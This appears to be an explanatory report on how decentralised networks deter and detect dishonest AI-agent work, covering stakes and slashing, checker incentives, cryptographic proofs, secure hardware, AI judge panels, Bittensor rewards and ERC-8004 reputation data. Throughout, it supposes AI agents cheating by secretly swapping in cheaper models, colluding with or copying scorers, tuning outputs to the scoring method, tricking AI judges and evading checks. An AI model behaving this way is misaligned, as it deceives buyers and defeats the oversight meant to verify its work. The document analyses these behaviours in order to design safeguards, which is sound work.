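Suppose a buyer pays an agent for an answer from a large model, and the agent can gain $10 by secretly using a cheaper one. A checker tests 5% of jobs and recognises every substitution. An agent that cheats keeps the $10 either way but loses its stake S in 5% of cases, so on average it earns 10 − 0.05S dollars more than an honest agent. Cheating is therefore less profitable than honesty once S exceeds 10/0.05 = $200. In general, the stake must exceed g/p to deter cheating, where g is the gain from cheating and p is the probability of detection.

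The stake can be slightly smaller if a caught agent also forfeits its gain. Cheating then brings in $10 in 95% of cases and costs S in the other 5%, so any stake above $190 is enough. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) use this version of the formula for their company's service, which runs language models and slashes operators that return false results. This version applies only if the contract can still withhold the gain after a check.

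Both figures assume that the agent does one job at a time. An agent with 100 open jobs could cheat on all of them before any check is complete and gain $1,000. If each job has a 5% chance of being checked, the agent will almost certainly be caught at least once, but it can lose its stake only once. Deterring this requires a stake of about $1,006, which is about five times the $200 stake for a single job but far less than 100 separate stakes.

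Many networks slash only part of a stake. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that this weakens the deterrent over time. If the contract takes 20% of the stake after each catch, the agent needs to lock $1,000 instead of $200. After the first catch, $800 remains, and the expected penalty for cheating again is 0.05 × 0.2 × 800 = $8. This is less than the $10 gain, so cheating is now profitable, and it becomes more profitable after each further catch.

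An agent that foresees this may cheat from the start. Let a be the share slashed and δ the factor by which the agent discounts each following day, mainly because it may leave the business. With one job a day, the stake must be at least g/(pa) × (1 + δpa/(1 − δ)) to deter constant cheating. In the example, that is $1,190 at δ = 0.95. Shang and colleagues assume values of δ from 0.92 to 0.98 and calculate that constant cheating would raise an operator's income by 1.5% to 8% in three existing systems. But their estimates of how often operators leave and the cost of locked money imply a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995. That would raise the minimum stake in the example to between roughly $1,660 and $2,990, so the problem may be worse than they report.

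Taking the whole stake closes this gap but makes mistakes more expensive. If checkers wrongly fail 1% of the honestly done jobs they test, an honest agent with a $200 stake loses an average of ten cents a job, through occasional losses of the full $200.

### Why checkers stop checking

The $200 stake works only if somebody keeps testing 5% of the jobs. Suppose a check costs $1, and the contract pays $100, half of the slashed stake, to whoever catches a cheat. If nobody cheats, a checker spends $1 on each check and earns nothing. A checker that cares about money will therefore stop checking, which makes cheating safe again.

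If a share x of jobs is dishonest, a check earns 100x − 1 on average, so checking is profitable only when x is above 1%. Cheating is profitable only when checkers test fewer than 5% of jobs. The two sides are in balance when 1% of jobs are dishonest and checkers test 5% of all jobs, which leaves 95% of the dishonest jobs undetected. In general, the share of dishonest jobs settles at c/R, where c is the cost of a check and R is the reward for catching a dishonest job.

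*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) derives this balance for AI work and adds a loss L that the checker suffers if a false result is accepted, which makes the cheating rate c/(R + L). A buyer who would lose $900 from a false answer keeps checking until cheating falls to 0.1%, so people who depend on an answer are better checkers than hired strangers.

A bigger stake doesn't reduce cheating in this balance. If the stake doubles to $400 and the reward stays at $100, checkers need to test only 2.5% of jobs to keep agents indifferent between cheating and honest work, and 1% of jobs are still dishonest. A bigger reward does reduce cheating, but it must stay well below the stake, because a cheat that runs a checker under a second address could report itself when it sees a real check coming and collect the reward. The cheat would then lose only the stake minus the reward, so with a $100 reward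 the stake should be above $300.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that if checking costs anything and checkers report only "success" or "fail", no payment rule has an equilibrium in which the agent and the checkers are all honest with certainty. The solution is to make checkers report something they can learn only by doing the work.

### Planted errors and surprise tests

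Checkers will keep looking for errors if there are always some to find. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposed rewarding checkers for finding errors and penalizing them for false alarms, but this leaves them unpaid when everyone is honest. A simulation study, *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020), found that the incentive to skip checks grew as invalid transactions became rarer, and suggested that operators might ensure that some transactions are invalid.

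Suppose a buyer secretly makes 2% of the jobs faulty. A check now earns at least 0.02 × 100 − 1 = $1 on average, even if no agent ever cheats. The buyer in effect pays for the checks, but only checkers that do the work can collect. The planted errors must resemble real cheating. If they are all obvious nonsense, a checker can skim for nonsense and miss an agent that cheats by using a cheaper model that writes fluent answers.

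*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* applies the idea to model training, where a planted error could spoil all the training after it. The trainer instead runs some stages with one of two alternative random seeds, which does no harm, and commits in advance to which stages these are. A checker earns money for each of these stages it finds, if it also names the right seed. Guessing would be wrong half the time and would cost more than the reward.

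Conway and colleagues propose a surprise test for checkers. The agent first publishes only a fingerprint of its answer. Each checker runs the task and computes a fingerprint of its own answer combined with its address. If that fingerprint, read as a number, is below a threshold, the checker must respond on the ledger or pay a fine. A checker that skipped the work can't tell whether it has to respond. If a check costs $0.001 and each checker has to respond 0.1% of the time, a fine above $1 makes checking worthwhile. Conway and colleagues put the extra cost at $0.002 per request.

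But the test shows only that a checker knows the answer. A dishonest agent could privately send its false answer to all the checkers, who could then pass the test without running anything. If none of them challenges the answer, the contract accepts it and nobody pays a fine.

### Four ways to check AI work

A checker can run the task again, verify a cryptographic proof, rely on secure hardware or ask a jury. The methods establish different things.

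| Method | What a passed check shows | Cost | What the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the task again | The stated model gives this output | About one extra run per checked job | Checkers that do the work |
| Cryptographic proof | The stated model gave this output | Currently 41 to 50 times the normal computing time for a 32-billion-parameter model | Mathematics and the proof software |
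| Secure hardware | An approved program ran on a genuine chip | Often little extra computing | The chip's maker, and whoever has access to the machine |
| Jury or oracle | Most voters accepted the answer | The voters' time, and a delay | The voters' honesty and judgement |

Checking work by running the task again is difficult because language models often give slightly different results on different machines. Rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and one changed word can alter everything after it. Alves and colleagues fixed the software, the random seed and the order of additions. Over 10,000 runs on Nvidia H100 chips, every result was identical, but none matched a run on the older A100. Checkers therefore need the same type of chip as the agent. Accepting near matches would avoid this requirement, but it would also make it easier for an agent to cheat by using a slightly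 cheaper model. In tests by Shang and colleagues on models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the signal used to detect a substitute was weaker when its cost was closer to that of the promised model.

When a checker and an agent disagree in Alves and colleagues' design, a committee reruns the task and votes, with votes weighted by stake. The agent keeps its stake only if at least two thirds of the vote confirms its output. Checkers with just over a third of the vote could therefore slash an honest agent's stake and receive part of what it loses. This does not contradict the design's security claim, which assumes that honest participants hold at least two thirds of the stake, but it gives checkers a motive to break that assumption.

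Conway and colleagues avoid the vote by having the two sides compare their states halfway through the computation, then halfway through whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on. About 30 rounds narrow a billion steps down to one disputed step, which a smart contract can run itself. A single honest checker can then defeat any number of dishonest ones, provided that it checked the work. Buyers have to wait until the challenge period ends.

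### What a cryptographic proof costs now

A cryptographic proof removes the need to run the task again. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that a proof for a model with 32 billion parameters takes 41 to 50 times as long as the normal computation. This is higher than the 10 to 20 times of 2023, but that figure was for GPT-2, a far smaller model. On one graphics processor, the proof for 4,096 tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. These are Solberg's own measurements, though the code is public.

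Much larger figures still circulate. In December, *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) gave a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that factor measures how much the calculation expands when a proof system encodes it, while Solberg's is a ratio of running times. The field is also moving fast. *NanoZK* (2026), published in March, had measured complete building blocks of a language model only at a small size and projected the resources needed for GPT-2. In June, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still described systems for realistic models as early-stage infrastructure and not a replacement for ordinary, high-volume use.

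A proof costs 6.4 cents, which is cheap for a job on which an agent could gain $10 by cheating but far too expensive for a one-cent weather forecast. A buyer could also demand proofs for a random 5% of answers and slash the stake if the agent fails to supply one. Proofs would then cost an average of about a third of a cent per answer.

However, the proof is too large for a smart contract to check. It takes up 134.8 MiB, and an ordinary processor core needs 19 seconds to verify it, so somebody still has to verify it elsewhere and report the result. The checker's problem shrinks because c falls, but it doesn't disappear. Solberg's proofs also leak information about the model, and about 20,000 of them are enough to reveal a secret model. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes, hides the model and produces proofs of about 18.8 MB, each covering only one token by default.

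The model in the proof also differs slightly from the one people normally use. Proofs need exact whole numbers, so Solberg converted the model to integer arithmetic. The converted version picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Two newer models, once converted, scored within 1.7 points of their originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A seller should therefore advertise the converted model's accuracy.

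### Secure hardware and its owner

Secure hardware shows which program it runs by signing a statement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. It adds little running time (9% for an image model in one design that Xia and colleagues cite), and companies use it more than any other method.

Researchers have broken such hardware repeatedly. Some read secrets from side channels such as timing, including on Intel's SGX. Others attached inexpensive equipment to a server's memory and extracted the keys that sign the statements. Nvidia does not promise to prevent sophisticated physical attacks on its H100, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

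Cloud customers may have little reason to worry about physical attacks, because the data centre is locked. On a public network, the operator that would profit from cheating may own the machine and can take as long as it likes to open it. If it stole the machine's signing key, it could sign false statements for every job it sells. It would then save money on thousands of jobs, with little chance of detection because buyers trusted the signature. Occasional checks by a different method would limit the damage.

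### A genuine run can give a bad answer

Suppose an agent orders a market report and receives a valid proof that the promised model wrote it. The proof would be valid even if the model had invented a sales figure. Running the task again would produce the same invented figure, and secure hardware would sign it. All three methods rule out a secret switch to a cheaper model, but they do not show that the model was suitable for the task or that its sources were true. An honest agent can also pass every check and still disappoint its customer, for example because the instructions were vague.

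Somebody therefore has to judge the answer itself. Some jobs come with their own test, such as a program that has to run or a prediction that later comes true. For most others, the network needs several judges, and AI models are the obvious cheap choice. Bittensor, which pays tokens for AI work, depends on this kind of scoring by checkers.

A panel of judges is more reliable than a single judge only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of five models misjudges 10% of reports. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If all five judges run the same model with the same instructions, they are wrong together 10% of the time, so the other four add cost without improving accuracy. A text that tricks one of them into approving it will also trick the rest. If the agent that wrote the report uses that model too, the panel may be worst at catching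 the errors the agent makes most often.

The payment rule can make this worse. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system in which a committee checks whether a model ran properly, gives an example rule that pays checkers 6 for agreeing with the accepted result and takes 2 for disagreeing. Its proof assumes that each checker is honest independently of the others. The rule suits questions on which all honest checkers should get the same result. If it were used to judge the quality of a report, a checker with a better model might find an error but expect an 80% chance that the majority would approve the report. Approving would earn the checker an average of 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = 4.4, while reporting the error would lose it an average of 0.4. So it would do better to approve, and better still to save money by running the same model as everyone else.

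Buyers can require the judges on a panel to use different models, but models trained on similar data may still make the same errors, so the number of brands is a poor measure of the panel's independence. A buyer could measure independence better by sending the panel reports with known mistakes and counting how many judges miss the same ones.

### A vote that went wrong

A dispute on the betting site Polymarket showed that human juries do not remove the problem. Polymarket leaves contested results to UMA, an oracle whose token holders vote on the answer. In March 2025, Polymarket had a market of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. UMA's voters settled it as "yes", although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. According to press reports, one large holder cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the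 votes, through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but gave no refunds.

A quarter of the votes was not enough to decide the dispute. But UMA takes a small part of the stake of voters who disagree with the majority, so a voter who expected "yes" to win had a reason to vote for it. The dispute was partly about what counted as an agreement, so the vote does not prove bad faith. It does show that an oracle can slash voters for being in the minority even when the minority has the better case. Bribes would add to this pressure.

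### The economic limits of a stake

Even if detection is certain, a stake deters cheating only when the gain is smaller than the stake. If an AI agent had decided the $7 million market alone, it would have needed a stake of more than $7 million, because it could have bet on the outcome and then declared itself the winner. With a 5% chance of detection, the stake would have had to exceed $140 million. The chance would be higher in practice, since the people who lost their bets would check the decision. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* notes that an infinite penalty would make the design problem trivial, but nobody can deposit an infinite sum. Large stakes also exclude agents without rich owners, which undermines free entry.

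In a related argument about Bitcoin, the economist Eric Budish wrote in 2018 that the network's regular payments to its block producers must be large compared with what an attacker could gain. Security therefore becomes more expensive as the value it protects grows. With stakes, the regular expense is the return the owner could have earned elsewhere on the locked money, which Shang and colleagues estimate at 0.013% to 0.020% a day.

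The table uses the earlier example of an agent that can gain $10 by cheating, with checks that cost $1. It assumes that the agent does one job a day, its stake stays locked for that day at the higher rate, and the buyer pays for the checks.

| Share of jobs checked | Minimum stake | Checking cost per job | Cost of locked money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | 1 cent | 20 cents | 21 cents |
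| 5% | $200 | 5 cents | 4 cents | 9 cents |
| 20% | $50 | 20 cents | 1 cent | 21 cents |

The best checking rate depends on how long the stake stays locked. If buyers have a week to challenge each job, the cost of locked money is seven times as high, and checking 20% of jobs becomes the cheapest of the three options, at 27 cents. Longer challenge periods make cheating easier to detect but tie up more money.

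Restaking reduces this cost by using a deposit that already secures Ethereum to back other services too. Suppose an operator pledges the same $1 million to ten services, each designed on the assumption that a cheat would lose $1 million. If the operator cheats all ten at once, it loses only $1 million, or $100,000 per service. An honest mistake in one service can also shrink the deposit that protects the other nine. The people running each service therefore need to know what else the deposit backs.

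Alves and colleagues advertise the millions of ether in the restaking system behind EigenAI as far more collateral than a separate AI network could offer. The size of that pool affects how hard it is to corrupt the committee that settles disputes, but other people's deposits don't deter a dishonest operator, which weighs its gain against its own stake.

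## Token rewards for shared AI work

Networks that use deposits to discourage bad work still need a way to pay for good work. If many people share the product, such as an AI model that anyone may use, each would rather let the others pay. Some networks instead pay contributors with newly issued tokens. The largest by market value is Bittensor. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded it in 2019 to adapt Bitcoin's reward system to AI, according to Fortune (2025).

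When a network pays for AI work with newly issued tokens, existing holders bear the cost because each of their tokens becomes a smaller share of the total. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) reports that Bittensor issues half a token of its currency, TAO, every 12 seconds, or 3,600 a day. That is about 13% a year of the roughly 10 million tokens in circulation. Holders have reason to accept this dilution only if they expect the work to make the network more valuable.

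### One reward round

Bittensor had 128 subnets in March 2026, each devoted to a task such as running language models or generating images. In each subnet, up to 192 miners do the task and up to 64 validators rate their work, according to CVJ.ch's *Bittensor und TAO*. A validator's influence depends on its stake, which includes tokens that other people delegate to it for a share of its earnings. A validator that gives a bad rating earns less but keeps its stake.

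A round lasts 72 minutes. Scorers send tasks to producers, judge the answers and divide 100% among the producers according to quality. The network then sets a ceiling for each producer, cuts any rating above it and issues the tokens. Producers get 41%, scorers 41% and the subnet's owner 18%. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the rule for producers, where Sᵢ is scorer i's share of the stake and wᵢⱼ is its rating of producer j:

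- Ceiling cⱼ = the highest rating that scorers with at least half the stake gave producer j, or exceeded
- Rank Rⱼ = Σᵢ Sᵢ × min(wᵢⱼ, cⱼ)
- Producer j's share of the producers' tokens = Rⱼ / Σₖ Rₖ

Suppose three scorers rate three producers, and scorer C wants to favour its ally Z.

| | Stake | Rating of X | Rating of Y | Rating of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 40% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Scorer B | 35% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
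| Scorer C | 25% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Ceiling | | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The network cuts C's rating of Z from 80% to 10%. The ranks are then 40% for X, 32.5% for Y and 10% for Z. These add up to 82.5%, so Z receives 10/82.5 = 12.1% of the producers' tokens. It would have received 27.5% without the ceiling, and 10% if C had rated honestly.

Scorers earn through bonds, which are claims on the rewards of the producers they rate. Each round typically changes a bond by only a tenth of the way towards its new value, so a scorer that spots a good producer early earns more than one that follows later. If ratings stay the same and the default penalty applies, a scorer's pay is proportional to its stake times the part of its ratings that survives the ceiling. Only 30 of C's 100 percentage points survive, so C gets 9.1% of the scorers' tokens instead of 25%. It has given up 15.9 points to win its ally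 2.1. (Some subnets use a newer formula for bonds.)

This protection is weaker when honest scorers disagree. If A sincerely rates Z at 20%, A and C together hold 65% of the stake, and C's inflated rating lifts Z's ceiling from 10% to 20%. The protection fails if C holds most of the stake. With 51%, C sets the ceilings, and the network cuts A's and B's honest ratings instead of C's. C then collects 78% of the scorers' tokens, and Z collects 70% of the producers'.

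### Why a colluding group should shrink

*BitTensor* (Rao, Steeves and colleagues, 2021), the network's design paper, addresses the danger of a "cabal", a group whose members rate only one another. A false rating looks the same as an honest one on the ledger, so the paper proposes multiplying each participant's rating by a trust score that rises steeply once the holders of more than half the stake support that participant. The current rule uses the ceiling instead. Under both methods, new tokens add to their owners' stake, so a group that earns less than its share in one round has less influence in the next.

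Rao and colleagues simulated a cabal with 49% of the stake. In the first round it earned 46.5% of the new tokens, which reduced its stake to 48.8%. The lower stake meant less trust and a worse result in the next round. The cabal's stake fell to 41% after 11 rounds and to about 0.01% after 100.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Honest participants hold more than half the stake.
- They actively rate one another, so their stake counts as one connected block.
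- They give the cabal no support.
- The cabal cannot buy more tokens on an exchange.
- The network issues enough new tokens to shift the balance.

The simulation increases the supply by 10% a round, so 100 rounds multiply it nearly 14,000-fold. TAO has a cap of 21 million, about twice the amount in circulation in March 2026, which leaves room for about eight such rounds. After those rounds, a cabal that started with 49% would still have about 45%. Subnets now have tokens with separate supplies, so the real figures would differ, but a large cabal might not dwindle as the simulation suggests.

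Bittensor's own simulations of the current rule also show a weaker guarantee. When honest ratings vary by about 40% around their average, a colluding group with 40% of the stake can eventually gain a majority if it does at least 30% of the useful work, which is less than its share of the stake. According to the documentation, ratings usually vary by 20% to 40%.

### Who holds the stake

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed 6.66 million daily records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake, and in only three subnets did they hold less than half. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could have formed a majority by stake. Rewards were less concentrated, with the richest 1% receiving a median of about 24%.

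The 90% figure is partly due to the network's design, which requires little or no stake from producers. But even among scorers alone, the richest 1% held a median of 66%. An honest majority of stake can therefore consist of a very small number of large scorers. Lui and Sun measured the opportunity for a takeover and did not find an actual one, and large holders have a lot to lose if the token collapses.

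Lui and Sun's second finding is less convincing. Producers' rewards correlated strongly with their own stake (0.5 to 0.8) but weakly with their "trust" score (0.1 to 0.3), from which Lui and Sun concluded that the network rewards wealth more than quality. But a producer's own stake does not appear in the formula for its reward, and the correlation may arise because successful producers keep the tokens they earn. The trust score is also a poor measure of quality, because it shows the share of a producer's rating that remains after the ceiling is applied. A producer that every scorer rates at 1% has perfect trust but, as it should for bad work, receives almost no reward.

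Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's effective stake at the 88th percentile. On past data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. An obvious way to avoid the cap is to split a large stake among many wallets. They also tried mixing the trust score into producers' ranks, which raised the correlation between trust and reward by up to 0.36 but nearly eliminated the one between stake and reward. This change would also strengthen the reward for agreement, whether or not the scorers were right. All these tests assume that nobody changes their behaviour in response. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company.

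### Copying the other scorers

Rating producers properly costs money, and the network pays scorers for being close to the consensus. If an honest scorer loses 10% of its ratings to the ceiling and a scorer that copies the consensus loses nothing, the copier earns 11% more per token and has no testing costs. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that many large copiers calculated the likely consensus from published scores. If copying spreads, a few honest scorers end up doing all the evaluation, and a good new producer waits longer for recognition.

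The remedy is to hide fresh ratings for several rounds, so that copiers have only old ones. Opentensor simulated this in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), using data from 30 subnets and an artificial copier that held 5% of the stake. With delays of up to about 23 hours, the copier's return fell below the median scorer's in 20 subnets, but it stayed higher in the other ten at every delay tested.

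Copying was worthwhile in all 30 subnets, even the 20 where hiding seemed to work. A copier that gave up could delegate its tokens to an honest scorer, which would normally keep 18% of the earnings, so copying is worthwhile as long as it brings in more than 82% of the normal return.

Bittensor introduced an encrypted version of this system in December 2024, according to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*. In August 2025, the staking company TrustedStake claimed that the difference in returns had become negligible, partly because of the new system (TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*). But if returns are equal, copiers still profit more because they avoid the cost of the work. Bittensor acknowledges that hiding ratings cannot help if producers' performance hardly changes, because an old rating is then as good as a new one.

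Opentensor suggested another method for work with no clear right answer. It pays two scorers based on how often they agree when rating the same answer, minus how often their ratings match when each rates a different, unrelated answer. Suppose half the answers are good, and two diligent scorers agree on 90% of the answers they both judge. Their ratings of unrelated answers would match only 50% of the time, so their net score is 40 points. Two scorers who approve everything would match 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. This works only if scorers cannot see each other's ratings before submitting their own.

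### Tuning answers to the score

Producers can also cheat by learning what scorers reward. Suppose a subnet rates translations by their similarity to those of one large commercial model. A producer can buy translations from that model, resell them, and get nearly perfect ratings. The network will then have paid for a service that customers could already buy. Honest scorers won't detect the problem because it lies in the scoring method itself.

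Cheating for token rewards is harder when the correct answer becomes known only after the work is submitted. In the Synthdata subnet, producers generate thousands of possible price paths, and scorers later check how well these captured the uncertainty, according to BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*. Producers cannot copy the answer in advance, but they still have an incentive to concentrate on the assets and time periods in the test.

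Filecoin, a storage network, pays providers to store data and requires cryptographic proofs that they are storing it. Code can check these proofs, so nobody has to score the providers subjectively and there are no ratings to copy. But the proofs don't show that anyone wanted the data, and most AI work has no equivalent proof of quality.

*Proof of Useful Attestation* (2026) proposes using fees as evidence of demand. In this design, voting weight is stake multiplied by a reputation that grows with the fees paid for valid work. A group can gain reputation by paying for its own work, but it cannot recover all the fees. Acting together reduces the cost by only about 12.5% per member for a group with a third of the voters. This result is theoretical, and a rich group could still decide the influence was worth the price.

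### When investors decide who gets paid

Bittensor also divides new TAO tokens among its subnets. Until February 2025, the 64 largest scorers set each subnet's share by vote. The network replaced that vote with a market the day after Lui and Sun's data end. Each subnet got its own token, which people buy with TAO from a pool, and a higher token price brought the subnet a larger share of the new TAO. Since November 2025, a subnet's share has depended on how much more TAO flows into it than out of it.

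A token's price can rise because of the rewards themselves. In these pools, adding 10 TAO to a reserve of 1,000 raises the price by about 2%, but adding it to a reserve of 10,000 raises the price by only 0.2%. So if participants reinvest their rewards in their own subnet, a small subnet's token rises faster, whether or not its work is any better. Using 406 days of prices up to March 2026, Maymin found that the smallest third of subnet tokens outperformed the largest third by an average of 1.01% a day. The advantage fell from 1.17% to 0.51% after the network halved the issue of TAO in December 2025, close to the halving his theory predicted. Thirteen months is a short sample, and Maymin co-owns a project on Bittensor, but the result is a good reason not to treat token prices as a measure of quality.

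The newer rule encourages subnets to attract money and keep it from leaving. *State of Bittensor*, a report by the crypto broker FalconX, found that several of the largest subnets spent most or all of their revenue on buying their own tokens. Subnets can also reduce outflows by destroying producers' rewards before they can sell them. On 16 April 2026, 67 of 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of these rewards, and 20 were destroying none. Destroying tokens protects investors from dilution, and some producers may have another source of income. But a subnet can then receive new TAO for attracting investors while paying its producers almost nothing.

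Producers who receive tokens lose income when the token's price falls. A producer with costs of $1,000 a day that earns the equivalent of 3 TAO a day would have made a small profit at Maymin's March price of $345. Bevah's *Top Reasons Why Bittensor (TAO) Price is Surging Today* (2026) reported a price of $264.83 for 7 September, at which the same producer would have lost about $205 a day. Good producers may leave when the price falls, which makes the product worse and gives investors another reason to sell. The halving had a similar effect, since the price would have had to double to keep producers' total pay the same in dollars.

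Participants must also trust whoever can change the reward rules. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, the Rao Foundation runs the nodes that produce Bittensor's blocks, and only a small group called the Triumvirate can upgrade the ledger's software. Steeves has published a plan to decentralise the protocol fully by about December 2027. Until then, Bittensor is open to producers and scorers but not to new block producers, so it is less public than a network like Ethereum.

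### Useful output and paying customers

The clearest joint product is a 72-billion-parameter language model, which participants had finished training by March 2026, according to CVJ.ch. This shows that token rewards can bring scattered machines together for a long and difficult job, but it is weak evidence of the model's quality. The scale is also modest by industry standards. BTC-ECHO cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that decentralised training runs are about 1,000 times smaller than those of frontier models. Decentralised runs were growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for centralised ones. If both rates lasted, the gap would close in about five years, but Epoch's researchers warned that catching up would take enormous resources.

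Some demand also comes from outside the network. The asset manager Grayscale called the Chutes subnet the leading provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to AI models. Grayscale also reported that an agent from another subnet, Ridges, had beaten Anthropic's Claude 4 on coding benchmarks. However, Claude 4 is an old model, and producers may have tuned the agent to the tests. Grayscale has applied to launch a TAO fund, so it has a financial interest in these claims.

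Customers on OpenRouter can go elsewhere, so their choice is better evidence than a rating from inside the network. But Chutes received 9.3% of all new tokens, worth about $115,000 a day at March prices, and could use that subsidy to attract customers by selling below cost. A better test would be whether customers stayed if Chutes charged enough to cover its costs.

Other subnets have produced much less. In May 2026, *From Yuma, with love (and Oro)*, published in the supporters' newsletter TAO Times, described Blockmachine as "possibly" the first subnet to launch with a real product, paying customers and revenue. Blockmachine sells access to blockchain data, not AI. A few subnets have produced useful joint work, but competition for tokens seems to be the main activity across the network. Token rewards can hardly have motivated useful work in the 67 subnets that destroyed nearly all of their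 producers' rewards.

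## Identity and reputation

Escrow, deposits and token rewards all require somebody to put up money. A lasting identity can support cooperation without that, because an agent that wants to keep trading under its name loses future partners if it cheats. This works only if the agent cannot easily get a new name, but new names are usually easy to get on public networks.

### How a record replaces a contract

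When agents repeatedly swap computing time, cooperation holds without a contract if the chance of another round is always at least one half and no agent cooperates again with one that has cheated. An agent that cheats then gains 1 once (a payoff of 3 instead of 2) but loses 1 in every later round (1 instead of 2).

For two strangers, p is the chance that they will meet again, which may be close to zero on a network with thousands of agents. A public record of conduct raises p to the chance that an agent will trade with anyone again, because every later partner can look up how that agent behaved.

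An agent's record has to show whom it defected against and what that partner had done before. A simple count of defections would penalize agents that withhold cooperation to punish a cheat, which would discourage punishment. The record also depends on honest reports of what happened.

Permanent punishment is harsh on an honest agent that suffers a power cut, and often unnecessary. At p = 0.8, a cheat loses 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 on average over two rounds of punishment, more than the 1 it gained by cheating. After those two rounds, partners can cooperate with it again.

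### The price of a new name

The calculation changes if a cheat can discard its identity and return as a newcomer, a practice known as whitewashing. Suppose partners trust newcomers. With p = 0.8, an agent plays an average of four rounds after the first.

| An agent's plan at p = 0.8 | Average total payoff |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 |
| Cheat once and keep the name | 7 |
| Cheat every round, with free new names | 15 |
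| Cheat every round, with new names at 1.25 each | 10 |

When new names are free, an agent does best by cheating every round, so every agent would cheat and trust in newcomers would collapse. If a new name costs c and the chance of another round is p, a cheat gains 1 by defecting and expects to pay pc, because it needs the new name only if there is another round. Cheating stops being profitable when c is at least 1/p, which is 1.25 in this example, where p is 0.8. Raising the price does not deter cheating when p is below one half, because the cheat would keep its old name and accept the punishment. Short-lived agents therefore need to trade under a longer-lived owner's name.

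The price of a new identity, like a stake, has to grow with the number of deals that identity can have open at once. If an agent can cheat in 100 swaps at once, its next identity would have to cost 125. Limiting newcomers to one swap at a time avoids such a high entry fee.

If new names stay free, partners can protect themselves by treating newcomers badly. A newcomer might have to give its full hour and receive only 22.5 minutes in its first swap. It would get 0.75 instead of 2, so an agent that started again under a new name would lose the required 1.25. The established partner would get 2.625, and the pair's total would fall from 4 to 3.375. Honest newcomers would lose the same amount, and part of their loss would benefit nobody.

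Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when names are free. In their model, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment from players with good reputations. They also considered entry fees and identifiers that each person can obtain only once.

One party can also use Sybil identities to praise itself. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur argued that without a central authority to certify identities, a system can rule out Sybil identities only under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources. In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman showed that if a score depends only on the pattern of ratings, an attacker can build a copy of the whole network out of fake identities, with the same ratings between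 them. The copy gets the same scores as the original, so the fake counterpart of the best-rated participant also gets the top score. To avoid this, a scoring system has to start from participants that somebody already trusts.

### The three registries of ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is the main attempt to give AI agents a shared public record. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, published the first draft of this Ethereum standard in August 2025. According to Singh (2026), its authors came from the wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and defines three registries:

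- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file with its name, description and services. The owner can edit the file or sell the token.
- The Reputation Registry lets any address rate an agent, except those of the agent's owner and operators. A rating is a number with up to two labels and an optional link to evidence, such as a payment record.
- The Validation Registry would hold results from checkers that rerun a job, verify a proof or rely on secure hardware. It had no confirmed deployment on the main networks by mid-May 2026.

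The rules for ratings became looser over time. In the first draft, an agent that accepted a job authorised the customer to rate it. A later text on Ethereum's standards site kept this requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but included a warning that Sybil identities could still inflate the reputation of fake agents. The registry that went live has neither the authorisation requirement nor the score limit. When authorisation was required, an agent could refuse it to a customer who seemed likely to complain and grant it to its own Sybil identities. Now both dissatisfied customers and rivals who never bought anything can post ratings without the agent's permission.

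### What the registries contain

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three networks up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
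| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for posting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

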